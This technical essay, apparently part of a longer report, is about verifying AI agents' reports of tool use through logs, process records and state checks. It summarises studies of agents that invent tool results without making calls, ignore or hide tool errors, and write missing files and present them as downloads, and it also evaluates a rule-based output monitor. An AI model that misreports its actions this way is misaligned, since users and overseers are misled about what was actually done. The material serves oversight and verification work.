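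In other cases the command finishes, but the agent never collects the output. Suppose an agent starts a test suite in the background, edits some documentation and reports "all tests pass". The log shows the launch and the edits but no attempt to read the output file. The claim about the tests is undetermined, since they may have passed. If the agent had also said "I checked the test results", the log would contradict that claim, provided it covers every way the agent could have seen them.

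Those ways include the file-reading tool and shell commands such as `tail`. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, part of the documentation of another agent system, describes an option that sends a job's output to the model when the job finishes, so the model can learn the result without another call. The timing of a read also matters. If the agent opened the file when 12 of 200 tests had run and saw no failures, the entry does not support a claim about the other 188.

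### Which later entry shows that a server is running

The claim "the server is running" needs evidence from after the launch, preferably from just before the agent makes the claim. The table lists log entries that agents commonly produce.

| Later entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `ps aux \| grep server` returns 0 | almost nothing, because `grep` often finds its own command in the list | whether a server process exists |
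| `kill -0 4512` returns 0 | a process with the number 4512 exists | whether it is the server and accepts requests |
| The server's output includes "listening on port 3000" | the server became ready | whether it has crashed since |
| `curl localhost:3000` returns 0 | some program answered on that port | which program, and whether it sent an error page |
| `curl -f localhost:3000/version` returns the new version number | the new server answered a request | whether it will still be there later |

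The request in the fourth row would be misleading for the server that crashed after two seconds. That server crashed because another program was using its port, so the other program would answer the web request sent by `curl`. If that program is an older copy of the same server, the page may even look right. `curl` also returns exit code 0 for an error page unless it is run with `-f`.

The entry to look for is in the last row, a successful request made after the launch that returned an answer only the new server could have given. It supports the claim that the server was running at that time. An agent can easily make such a request before it writes its report, and if it includes the time of the request, it claims no more than the log can support.

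### What a timeout leaves open

When a tool runs on another machine, the harness sends a request and logs a timeout if no reply arrives in time. In the April 2026 settings, Codex waited 60 seconds for an MCP tool by default. After a timeout, the request may have been lost or stuck in a queue, so that the action never started. The tool may have started and still be running. Or it may have finished, successfully or not, and the reply was lost. The log is the same in all three cases because the harness received no reply.

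After a timeout, the log therefore doesn't show whether "I sent the email" or "the email failed to send" is true. The second claim is an easy mistake to make because harnesses often present timeouts as errors. It can also do more harm, because a user who believes it may send the message again. An accurate report would be "I tried to send the email and got no reply". Sending a cancellation after the timeout doesn't establish that the email wasn't sent, since the cancellation can arrive too late.

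A "timeout" can also mean that only the wait ended. In Docker's system, a call that waits for a background job stops waiting after 60 seconds by default, returns the output so far with a notice, and leaves the job running. If the job finishes a minute later, a checker that treated the timeout as a failed command would wrongly contradict the claim that the job completed.

### One email or two?

Agents and harnesses often retry after a timeout. If the log shows a timeout followed by a success, the agent will probably report "I sent one email". The following calculation uses illustrative numbers, not measurements, to show how likely that report is to be true.

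Assume that 2% of requests get lost on the way to the mail service, and that the service sends an email for every request that arrives. Assume also that 3% of its replies get lost on the way back, that losses are independent of each other, and that no timeout has any other cause. Out of 10,000 first attempts, 200 requests never arrive. Of the 9,800 that do, 294 lose their reply. The harness logs a timeout for all 494, and in 294 of them the email has gone out:

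P(email sent | timeout) = (0.98 × 0.03) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.0294 / 0.0494 ≈ 0.60

The later success doesn't change this figure, because under these assumptions the second attempt is equally likely to succeed whatever happened to the first. There is therefore about a 60% chance that the recipient has two emails, so "I sent one email" is probably false.

Further timeouts make it worse, as the table shows.

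| The log shows | Probability of exactly one email | Expected number of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Success at once | 100% | 1 |
| 1 timeout, then success | 40% | 1.6 |
| 2 timeouts, then success | 16% | 2.2 |
| 3 timeouts, then success | 7% | 2.8 |

The result depends on which loss is more common. If 10% of requests were lost instead of 2%, the probability that the first email had gone out would fall to about 21%. If the loss rates stayed at their original values but 5% of the requests that arrive took longer than the timeout and still went through, the probability would rise to about 79%. Real rates differ between services, and an operator who has both the client's and the server's records can measure them.

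In this example, duplicates occur in only about 3% of all tasks, so an agent that always reports one email is right about 97% of the time. The errors are concentrated in the tasks whose logs show a timeout, so a checker with limited time should look at those. The mail account's sent folder would normally show how many messages the service accepted, though not how many it delivered.

### Idempotency keys

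An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent, but sending an email, charging a card or adding a line to a file is not. Retrying an idempotent action is usually harmless, and the checker doesn't need to determine which attempt took effect.

An *idempotency key* gives other actions the same property. The client creates a unique identifier for the intended action and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the key with the outcome. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome instead of acting again. In the email example, the second attempt would return the lost reply, and only one email would be sent. If both log entries show the same key and the service honours keys, the claim "I sent one email" is supported.

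This works only if every attempt at an action uses the same key. If the harness creates a key for each tool call, a retry inside that call reuses the key. But if the model issues a second call after a timeout, that call gets a new key and the service sends a second email. A better design would let the model mark a call as a repeat of an earlier one. The service must also reserve the key before it acts, or two attempts that arrive close together could both go through. Services generally discard keys eventually, so a retry the next day may count as new.

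An explicit refusal is easier to interpret than a timeout. The Codex server rejects new requests when its incoming queue is full, with a message to try again later, which indicates that it hasn't begun the work. But the documentation of *codex sdk go*, a toolkit for controlling Codex from Go programs, warns that recognising an overload error does not prove that a retry is safe. The caller has to decide that based on whether the operation is idempotent.

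### Retries inside a single entry

Many network libraries retry failed requests automatically. The harness logs only its single call to the library, so one log entry may cover several requests. Codex, for example, retried failed requests to its language model provider up to four times by default in the April 2026 settings. Those retries mostly add delay, since the model only produces text. A tool that sends email may use a library that also retries, and each retry can send another email.

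Hidden retries also make more log entries uncertain. With the loss rates from the email example and a library that retries after every timeout, almost every log shows one call and one success. In about 3% of these successes the action ran more than once, and a checker can no longer tell which ones to examine. Counting entries normally shows how often an action took place, but here it gives only a minimum.

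A call's duration may hint at a retry. If sending an email usually takes one second and one call took 62 seconds, the library likely hit a 60-second timeout and tried again. A tool that returned the number of attempts along with its result would provide better evidence, as would the service's own log.

### Reports that leave out failed attempts

An agent may also try something six times, succeed on the last attempt and report only the success. The last log entry then supports the claim "the tests pass", but the earlier entries contradict "the tests passed first time". Leaving out the failures is often reasonable, because most users don't want to hear about every mistyped path. It becomes misleading when the failures are themselves evidence. For example, if a test passes at random 30% of the time, an agent that runs it up to five times has an 83% chance of seeing a pass, even if the code never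 changes. Failed attempts can also leave something behind, such as half-imported data. A checker should therefore list all the attempts at an action instead of stopping at the first success.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents recover from calls that fail because they rest on a false assumption about the workspace, such as a call to open a file that doesn't exist or import a module that isn't installed. The paper labels these calls "hallucinated", but the agent did issue them, unlike calls that an agent invents in its report. In 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model fix software bugs, about 8% of the 120,801 calls were of this kind. The runs came from a public collection released in 2024. These calls occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the runs that solved the task, so even when an agent truthfully reports "I fixed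 the bug", its run often includes failed calls.

Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with such a call and had an identifiable target. In 1,120 of them, about 70%, the agent eventually ran the intended command successfully with a correct reference to the target. This took a median of three steps, so a checker that compares only neighbouring log entries will often fail to connect the error with its correction. Unlike a repeated email, these retries usually require the agent to change the command before it can work.

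Shan and colleagues describe the remaining 30.3% in one place as never retried and in another as never reaching a successful retry. The second description better fits their definition of recovery, which requires success. If it is correct, some of these agents may have retried and failed. The study therefore shows that agents retried in at least about 70% of the episodes, but not how many gave up without retrying. It also excludes editor commands that the harness rejected, because agents rarely repeat those, and it doesn't cover timeouts. The 70% should not be read as a general retry rate for failed calls, least of all for newer models.

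Shan and colleagues also built a detector that checks a call's assumptions before the call runs. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 72% of the faulty calls. They let it block the calls it flagged in 79 tasks where it had flagged one. The agents' running time fell by 15.8%, and the number of tasks they solved stayed at 48. Blocking also makes the log easier to read, because a blocked call certainly did not run.

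## Tools that report success without the effect

A *silent error* occurs when a tool call returns on time, in the expected format and without an error flag, but the result is wrong or the action had no effect. Unlike a timeout or a missing exit status, it gives a checker no warning. *RITE* (2026), a study of silent tool errors in online shopping agents, limits the term to wrong values returned by a tool and excludes the agent's own planning mistakes. A wider definition is more useful for checking reports, because a log entry for a successful call on the wrong customer looks just like one for the right customer.

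### Five kinds of silent error

The table gives an invented log entry for each of five mechanisms, with a false report that an agent might base on it.

| Mechanism | Log entry | Agent's report | Verdict from the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message inside a successful response | `get_page("pricing")` → HTTP 200, "Error 400: invalid request" | "I read the pricing page" | contradicted by the text of the result |
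| Request accepted but not yet carried out | `export_report("Q3")` → HTTP 202, job 881 | "I exported the report" | undetermined |
| Operation that changed nothing | `UPDATE customers SET plan='pro' WHERE id=4127` → `UPDATE 0` | "I upgraded the customer" | contradicted by the row count |
| Valid call on the wrong target | `cancel_order(5821)` → success | "I cancelled your order" | contradicted, if the checker knows that the user asked about order 5812 |
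| Stale or partial data | `list_orders(customer=88)` → 100 orders | "The customer has 100 orders" | undetermined |

A tool call can return an error message and still be marked successful, because the HTTP status and the MCP error flag often show only whether the request and response were delivered. For example, a web server may send an error page with status 200, and the *wrapper*, the code that turns a web service into a tool, then reports success. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a bug saved an HTTP 400 error page to a cache. A model later read the cache, a step that a log would correctly record as successful, and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

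*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens. An automatic detector flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. Most of the flagged responses came from 54 tools, and some were HTTP errors inside successful replies. The detector misses many faults, and nobody confirmed every flag, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

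HTTP has a separate status, 202, for a request that the server has accepted but not finished processing. A mail server's positive reply similarly means that the server has taken responsibility for the message. If delivery fails, a notice goes to the sender's address later, perhaps after the agent's run has ended. Both replies are accurate, but if a wrapper shortens them to "success" or "sent", the log no longer shows that the work was still pending. If the log keeps the original status, a checker can look for a later entry showing that the job finished.

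A database update that matches no rows is also a valid operation. PostgreSQL includes the number of updated rows in its reply, as in `UPDATE 1`, but a wrapper that returns only "OK" discards that number. Even `UPDATE 1` doesn't prove that the change was saved. If the update belongs to a transaction that the agent never commits, the database discards the change when the connection closes. Other tools give no count. `sed -i 's/timeout=30/timeout=60/' config.ini` returns 0 without a message whether or not the old setting is in the file.

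A checker can find a wrong target by comparing the call's arguments with the report, but only if the report names the target. A report such as "I cancelled your order" doesn't name it, so the checker also needs the user's request. The target can be wrong even when the arguments are right. For example, the same `UPDATE` command may go to a test database or to the live one, depending on a connection setting that the log doesn't contain. Search tools can also return something similar to the requested item instead of the item itself. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found that the search in ChIP-Atlas, a biology database, returned similar matches instead of exact ones and in one test did not distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form.

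Rules that check only whether the agent used a tool can't catch these cases. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from technical datasheets, tested two such rules on runs in which the agent lacked the tools for finding or cross-checking a value. The rules caught every planted failure, but this was guaranteed because they checked for use of the missing tools. An agent that used its tools on the wrong document would have passed.

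Partial data is hard to detect because the agent's report matches the log. Singh and colleagues give the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". They audited 15 scientific resources through ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects models to scientific databases, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. The database's programming interface accounted for 52 of these and the wrapper for 25. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences. The test cases targeted suspected faults, so 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often such tools fail. The agent generally told the user about open failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that results might be truncated.

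For the order list in the table, the log supports the claim "the tool returned 100 orders" but not "the customer has 100 orders". A total count in the result would show how many orders the customer has. To tell whether a value is stale, a checker needs to know when the service last updated it, which is usually not the time in the log entry.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), explain why success at each step doesn't establish success overall. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B over a network. A program on A reads the file from disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program on B writes it to disk. A disk fault, software mistake, memory error, lost packet or crash could spoil the copy.

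A network that guarantees delivery of every packet removes only one of these threats, so the file-transfer program needs its own check. B reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents), and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but does not affect whether the final copy is correct.

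A network at M.I.T. verified packets on every hop between gateways, the machines that linked its parts. Programmers assumed that these checks made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted an operating system's source files, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

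A tool-call log often has the same limitation as those hop checks, since an entry shows only that a request went out and the next system replied. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving program had acted on the message. Only that program could confirm this. An HTTP 202 similarly confirms that a request was accepted, not that it was carried out.

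How far the end-to-end argument applies to an agent's report depends on the claim, because the claim determines where the "end" is. If the agent says "I handed the email to the mail server", the server's acceptance confirms it. "The email reached Alice" needs evidence from Alice's mailbox, and "Alice knows about the meeting" probably needs an answer from Alice. Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and advise care in identifying the ends.

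Some log entries come from the system where the change is made. For example, a database can store a row and return the stored values in its reply, or an agent can read a file back after writing it. Either entry is good evidence that the change took effect. The end-to-end argument is therefore an objection to treating an intermediate system's "success" as proof of the final effect, not to logs in general.

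A defender of log checks can also argue that a log can refute a claim even when it can't confirm one. If any necessary step failed, the call didn't have its effect. For example, if the server rejected a call to email Alice before the tool ran, the email didn't reach her through that call, and nobody needs to look in her mailbox to know that. The harness already logs every call, including reads that change nothing, whereas a state check needs access to the affected system and usually some code for each type of action.

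Saltzer and colleagues similarly defend low-level checks for their efficiency. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and the program can only resend the whole file, a file of 100 packets arrives intact about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. Resending lost packets inside the network saves a lot of work, but the final check is still necessary.

Log checks can reduce the need to check the system's actual state. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 action claims are false, and that log checks catch 40 of them. The other 10 rest on silent errors, where the tool reported success but the action had no effect. Rejecting the 40 leaves 960 claims, of which about 1% are false. State checks on all 960 might find the rest, but an operator could reasonably limit them to payments, deletions and other actions where a mistake would be serious. If 40 of the false claims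 rested on silent errors instead, log checks would catch only 10, and about 4% of the remaining 990 would be false. Relying on logs is therefore most justified for tools that report their failures.

### Whether agents notice silent errors

An agent that notices a silent error can investigate or mention it, and so can avoid making a false claim in its report. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, ran an early experiment on whether models notice such errors, using a broken calculator. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave five models each problem with a wrong calculator result. The result had one changed digit, digits added or removed, or the wrong sign.

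The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 47% from the same model's best result without a calculator. A warning that the tool might be wrong helped weaker models most. GPT-3.5, when asked to reason before answering, rose from 46% to 81% correct, while GPT-4 rose only from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject results, half of which were wrong. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, accuracy ranged from 62% for Command-R to 92% for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results as well. In a harder test, two models judged the output of a simulated household robot's software, which sometimes misidentified objects or planned impossible moves. Their best F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100.

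Arithmetic is easier to check because a model can work out the answer itself and compare it with the tool's result. It can't check in this way whether an email arrived or how many orders a customer has. Later experiments use tasks closer to an agent's normal work.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks with simulated tools that sometimes returned explicit errors, such as HTTP 404, or well-formed but wrong results, such as a negative stock count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults, 49% when one call returned an explicit error, and about 6% when one call returned a wrong result. A prompt that warned about failures raised completion in the wrong-result case to about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from about 7% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These completion rates don't show whether a model failed to notice a fault or noticed it and failed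 to recover.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separately measured whether agents noticed faults, using 1,920 runs with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Most runs were set up to contain one fault. In the silent condition, the tool did its work but returned a changed value, for example a number off by 20 to 60% or a list missing one item. Another model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

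| What the tool returned | Share of runs in which the agent saw a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Given the 26.8% in the last row, some of the apparent detections of wrong values may have been general suspicion. On the other hand, an agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

Kraishan also tested whether instructing two Claude Haiku models to check each result would help. It did not; the detection rate for wrong values was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that judging a single output on request, as in *Tools Fail*, is easier than spotting an anomaly during a longer task. But Zhu and colleagues also tested agents in the middle of tasks, and a warning helped them. The wording of the warning, the kind of fault or the choice of models may explain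 the difference. Neither study covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may notice more faults.

Ordinary software can also look for silent errors. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive or that a returned customer number matches the requested one. It flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results on difficult tasks from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, but only about 46% of faults modelled on Wu's incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but just 6 of 27 in plausible text. A checker with such rules would flag a negative price in the log but could easily miss an outdated paragraph.

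In the one system Wu studied, people reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while automated tests kept passing. The system's operator chose and classified the 22 incidents, all of which had gone unnoticed for some time.

### Operating-system process records

The operating system starts every local program, so it can record the program's name, arguments, parent process, start time and exit status. On Linux, eBPF runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, without changes to the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to monitor network and kernel events and to connect the messages between an agent and its model to their effects on the machine.

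Process records help most with compound commands. For the build line `cd build && make | tee log.txt; echo done`, they show whether `make` started and what status it returned. The logged status shows neither. If `make` is absent from a complete record, the claim "I ran the build" is false. The shell runs `cd` and `echo` itself, so these normally leave no process record. Process records can also show what a script such as `deploy.sh` started, or that a background server crashed after the harness closed its log entry.

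The kernel assigns process numbers but doesn't track tool-call identifiers. If the harness starts a new shell for each call, a checker can trace a program to the right call through its parent process. If one shell stays open, or several agents work on the same machine, the checker has to match the records by time and command text. Wang and colleagues class such a link as an inferred record. A harness could avoid much of this guesswork by putting the call's identifier in an environment variable, provided that the recorder saves it. By default, programs pass these variables on to the programs they start.

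Process records on the agent's machine can't confirm remote effects. When `cancel_order` runs on a company's server, the local records show only a network connection, which may look much the same whether the server cancelled the order, queued the request or refused it. Process records also don't reveal most silent errors on the local machine. The `sed` command that replaced nothing has an exit status of 0 in the kernel's record too. Even a record of file writes might not help, because GNU `sed -i` rewrites the file whether or not it finds the text.

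### State checks

τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, scores agents by a state check. It compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, also tests the final state, but in a way that accepts different valid solutions.

These benchmarks measure whether the agent did the task, not whether its report is true. An agent that fails and admits it gets the same database score as one that fails and claims success. Checking a report requires comparing the database with the agent's claim. For "I cancelled order 5812", the checker only needs to look up that order's status.

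A narrow check of this kind is also more reliable than comparing the whole state with an earlier run. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A checker that treated every difference as a fault would raise a false alarm in more than a third of fault-free runs.

State checks can catch several of the errors in the first table. They would show that customer 4127 is still on the old plan, order 5812 is still open, and the third-quarter report is not in the export folder. A check can be as simple as listing a folder's contents, which is especially useful before an agent moves files into a folder it has supposedly created.

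A check made too early can contradict a true claim. An export, for example, may need another minute to finish. Many services keep several copies of their data, and a read just after a write may reach a copy that has not yet received the change. If the check comes too late, someone may have changed the record again.

Even a well-timed check doesn't show who caused the effect. If order 5812 is cancelled, the customer may have cancelled it on the website, or it may have been cancelled before the agent began. Checking the order before the run rules out an earlier cancellation. To rule out a cancellation by the customer, the checker needs a log entry with the right order number and time, or a database record showing that an account used only by the agent made the change.

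State checks don't cover what an agent read. In Kraishan's experiment, 60.4% of the runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the normal rate of 63.3%. Yet the agents failed to notice the wrong value in 41% of cases. The error could reach the user through the agent's report without leaving a trace in the database. The log shows which value the tool returned, but checking whether that value was right requires a second source.

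The table summarises what each record can confirm about one action, assuming that the record itself is accurate.

| Record | Issued | Executed | Completed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry without a result | yes | no | no | no |
| Log entry with the tool's result | yes | yes, if the result shows that the tool ran | usually, but not after a 202 or a background launch | only if the result comes from where the effect should be |
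| Process records | only by inference | yes, for local programs | yes, for local programs, with exit status | no |
| State check after the action | no | no | no | the effect is there, but its cause and time are unknown |
| State checks before and after | no | no | no | the change happened between the checks, but its cause is unknown |
| Log entry with result and both state checks | yes | yes, if the result shows that the tool ran | as for the log entry | yes, unless something else could have made the same change |

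## Experiments on how often agents misreport their tool use

An agent can misreport its tool use in three main ways. It may report a result without making a call, ignore an error that the tool returned, or repeat a wrong result that looked valid. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London and the agent answers "14°C". The user would see the same answer whether the agent made no call, guessed after a timeout, or repeated a temperature that the tool had returned for Manchester, but the log would be different in each case.

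### A validator that recomputes the tools' results

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) re-scored 33,583 recorded runs from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of these tools are deterministic, so the same arguments always give the same result. This means ordinary code can work out what each tool should have returned and compare the run with it. Gurram's program, the *validator*, makes four checks.

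- **Tools:** the agent executed every call that the task requires, in the right order where order matters.
- **Parameters:** the arguments that the tool received match the user's request.
- **State:** in tasks that change something, the agent made exactly the requested changes.
- **Answer:** the final answer contains every required value, and each value in it comes from the correct tool result, the request or a simple calculation.

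A run counts as correct only if it passes every check that applies. The validator works out the correct calls from the user's request because the benchmark's answer key conflicted with the request in 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could score. Gurram also reran all 10,396 successful recorded calls to deterministic tools and got the same results, except for the dates in forecasts.

The usual way to score such runs is to compare the final answer with a reference text, by matching words or by asking a language model to judge. The references in this benchmark only describe the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai"), so they can't be used to check a reported temperature. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% by word matching and 5.6% with the validator. It executed no tool in 94% of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough for a match.

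Human readers also accepted invented results. Three annotators labelled 100 runs using the same references, and the validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without executing a tool. One person compared all 18 with the recomputed results and sided with the validator in 16, leaving two unclear. This is weak evidence for the validator as a whole, because only one person judged the disagreements and the validator relies on the same recomputed results. But in the eight runs without a tool call, the log alone shows that the annotators were wrong.

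### Results reported without a call

Gurram counted a run as fabricated tool use if the agent received no tool output but claimed an action or result that required a tool. The rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. The table shows seven of the 13 agents. The middle column comes from a fixed rule, and the last comes from a language-model judge that was applied only to runs without a tool call.

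| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated tool use, all runs | Fabricated, runs without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | no such runs |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 1 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 97 of 126 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 131 of 190 |

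The rule's rates are lower bounds. About 96% of the runs it flagged were also fabrications according to the judge, but it flagged only about two thirds of the runs the judge classed as fabrications. Gurram treats the comparison as provisional until people have labelled these runs.

The last column shows that agents that make few calls don't always fabricate results. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always fabricated a result when it made no call, whereas GPT-4o-mini did so about a quarter of the time. Refusals, empty answers and statements of what the agent intended to do don't count as fabrication.

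The main cause was how the harness read the models' output. In 462 of the 469 runs where proprietary models made no call, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness gave priority to any line that began "Final Answer:", so it took that line and ended the run without executing the action. The model had written its answer before any tool could respond, so the answer contained the result the model predicted.

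In such a run, the model requested the call, at least in its text, so a record of its raw output would include the request, but a log of executed calls would have no entry for it. Both records contradict the claim that a tool returned 14°C. Running the action afterwards would not have corrected the answer unless the harness also discarded the early answer and prompted the model for a new one.

A harness can prevent much of this by stopping the model's output after an action or by rejecting an answer that follows an unexecuted action. Another remedy is *native function calling*, in which the model's interface keeps tool calls separate from ordinary text. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with native function calling.

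The rates therefore apply to a model in one harness. The models are also older, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, so we can't infer from the study how often the strongest models of autumn 2026 invent tool results.

### One wrong argument

Gurram also tested what happens when a call runs normally on the wrong target. The harness intercepted the model's first call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's number. The agent could notice the change only from the result. Each of the 1,085 comparisons paired such a run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task.

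The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points. This average includes many runs in which the model executed no call, so the wrong argument had no effect in those runs. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed its calls without a validation error, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats the second comparison as descriptive because the altered argument could affect which runs fall into this group.

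In 286 pairs, a correct run became wrong. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those, the argument the agent had written was correct. A log that stored only the model's request would show a lookup for London, and a checker might well accept the answer. Gurram's records include both the argument the model wrote and the one the tool received, which a checker needs to find the mismatch.

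When a panel of three language-model judges scored the same pairs, the increase was only 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the altered argument, so they recorded few changes from right to wrong. Scoring by word matching gave a decrease of 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference. Gurram used judges in earlier versions of the paper and withdrew several of its claims after switching to the validator.

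Without the tool-call log, two models could look robust to the wrong argument because their error rates barely changed. Gemini-2.0-Flash had an error rate of about 95% in both conditions, since it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose by only 2.9 points, mostly because its calls often failed validation.

### A pilot with real tools and a monitor that withheld answers

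Simulated tools might make agents behave differently, so Gurram had four OpenAI models each do 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. Fabrication occurred in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance for equivalence. GPT-4.1's rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, and its result did not meet the criterion for equivalence. This pilot used different tasks from the main study, so it doesn't show that the wrong-argument result would hold with real tools.

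Gurram also built a rule-based monitor that withholds an answer if, for example, two tool calls have failed or the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers. The share of tasks with a wrong answer, as judged by word matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often.

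The monitor looked worse when Gurram re-scored these runs with the validator. On 186 tasks where the monitor withheld an answer, the same model without the monitor had been wrong 100 times. A random 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the gap may come from variation between runs, but there is no sign here that the monitor picks out wrong answers. One reason is that the number rule wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

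The monitor also missed the two failures that Gurram had studied. A call with a wrong but valid argument runs without an error, so it doesn't trigger the first rule. The number rule had nothing to compare when the agent made no call. A simpler rule that rejects any claimed tool result in a run with no calls would catch the second failure.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

Agents skip tool calls more often than they make false claims about them, because an agent may answer from memory without saying that it used a tool. The benchmark *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures skipping across 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one the model is likely to remember. An answer with the remembered value suggests that the model did not use the tool's result. The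 other 250 tasks need no tool.

Soni tested 19 models and labelled each run by majority vote among a rule-based program and two language-model judges. The models skipped the necessary call in 11.8 to 28.5% of tasks. They called the tool but ignored its result in 0.7 to 30.4%, and added invented details to a result in 0.1 to 2.4%. Skipping was more common than ignoring the result in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

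An agent that skips a tool and answers from memory misreports its tool use only if it presents the answer as a tool result, so these skip rates don't measure fabricated tool use. Two models that Soni left out of the ranking, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, did fabricate tool results. Neither produced a valid executed call in the tasks that needed a tool, but some of their answers began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible values. The answer format prescribed in Soni's prompts may have encouraged this phrasing, and the software that reads tool calls may have been partly responsible for Mistral-7B's lack of valid calls.

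Agents can also ignore a correct tool result. Comparing the answer with the log reveals this, because the log holds the right value. Ignoring correct results was most common in finance, where Soni suggests that prices and ratios the model remembers compete with the tool's figures.

### Errors that agents received but did not report

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which the intended route was blocked. The tools returned explicit error messages, but many agents did not mention them. GPT-5, one of the 11 models, judged whether the final answer disclosed the problem or the true source of the information.

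| Situation | What the judge counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool returns an error | failure not reported | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the answer | problem not reported | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | undisclosed use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent has no download tool | download failure not reported | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
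| The file to download does not exist | download failure not reported | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as the download, in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of the tasks where the file did not exist. These figures exclude files that the agent had marked as synthetic. Such cases are easy to spot in a log, which contains no download but has a `write_file` call whose argument is the full text of the supposedly downloaded document.

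The other figures are harder to interpret as rates of false claims, because many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. If the agent replies only "B" after failing to open the file, it hides an important failure from the user but doesn't claim to have read the file. The judge counts this as concealment, whereas a checker that extracts action claims from the report would find no claims to check.

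When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems lowered the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. The harness's standard prompt included the line "Don't give up!", which may have raised the rate, although Guo and colleagues consider it ordinary encouragement.

### Errors that the result did not signal

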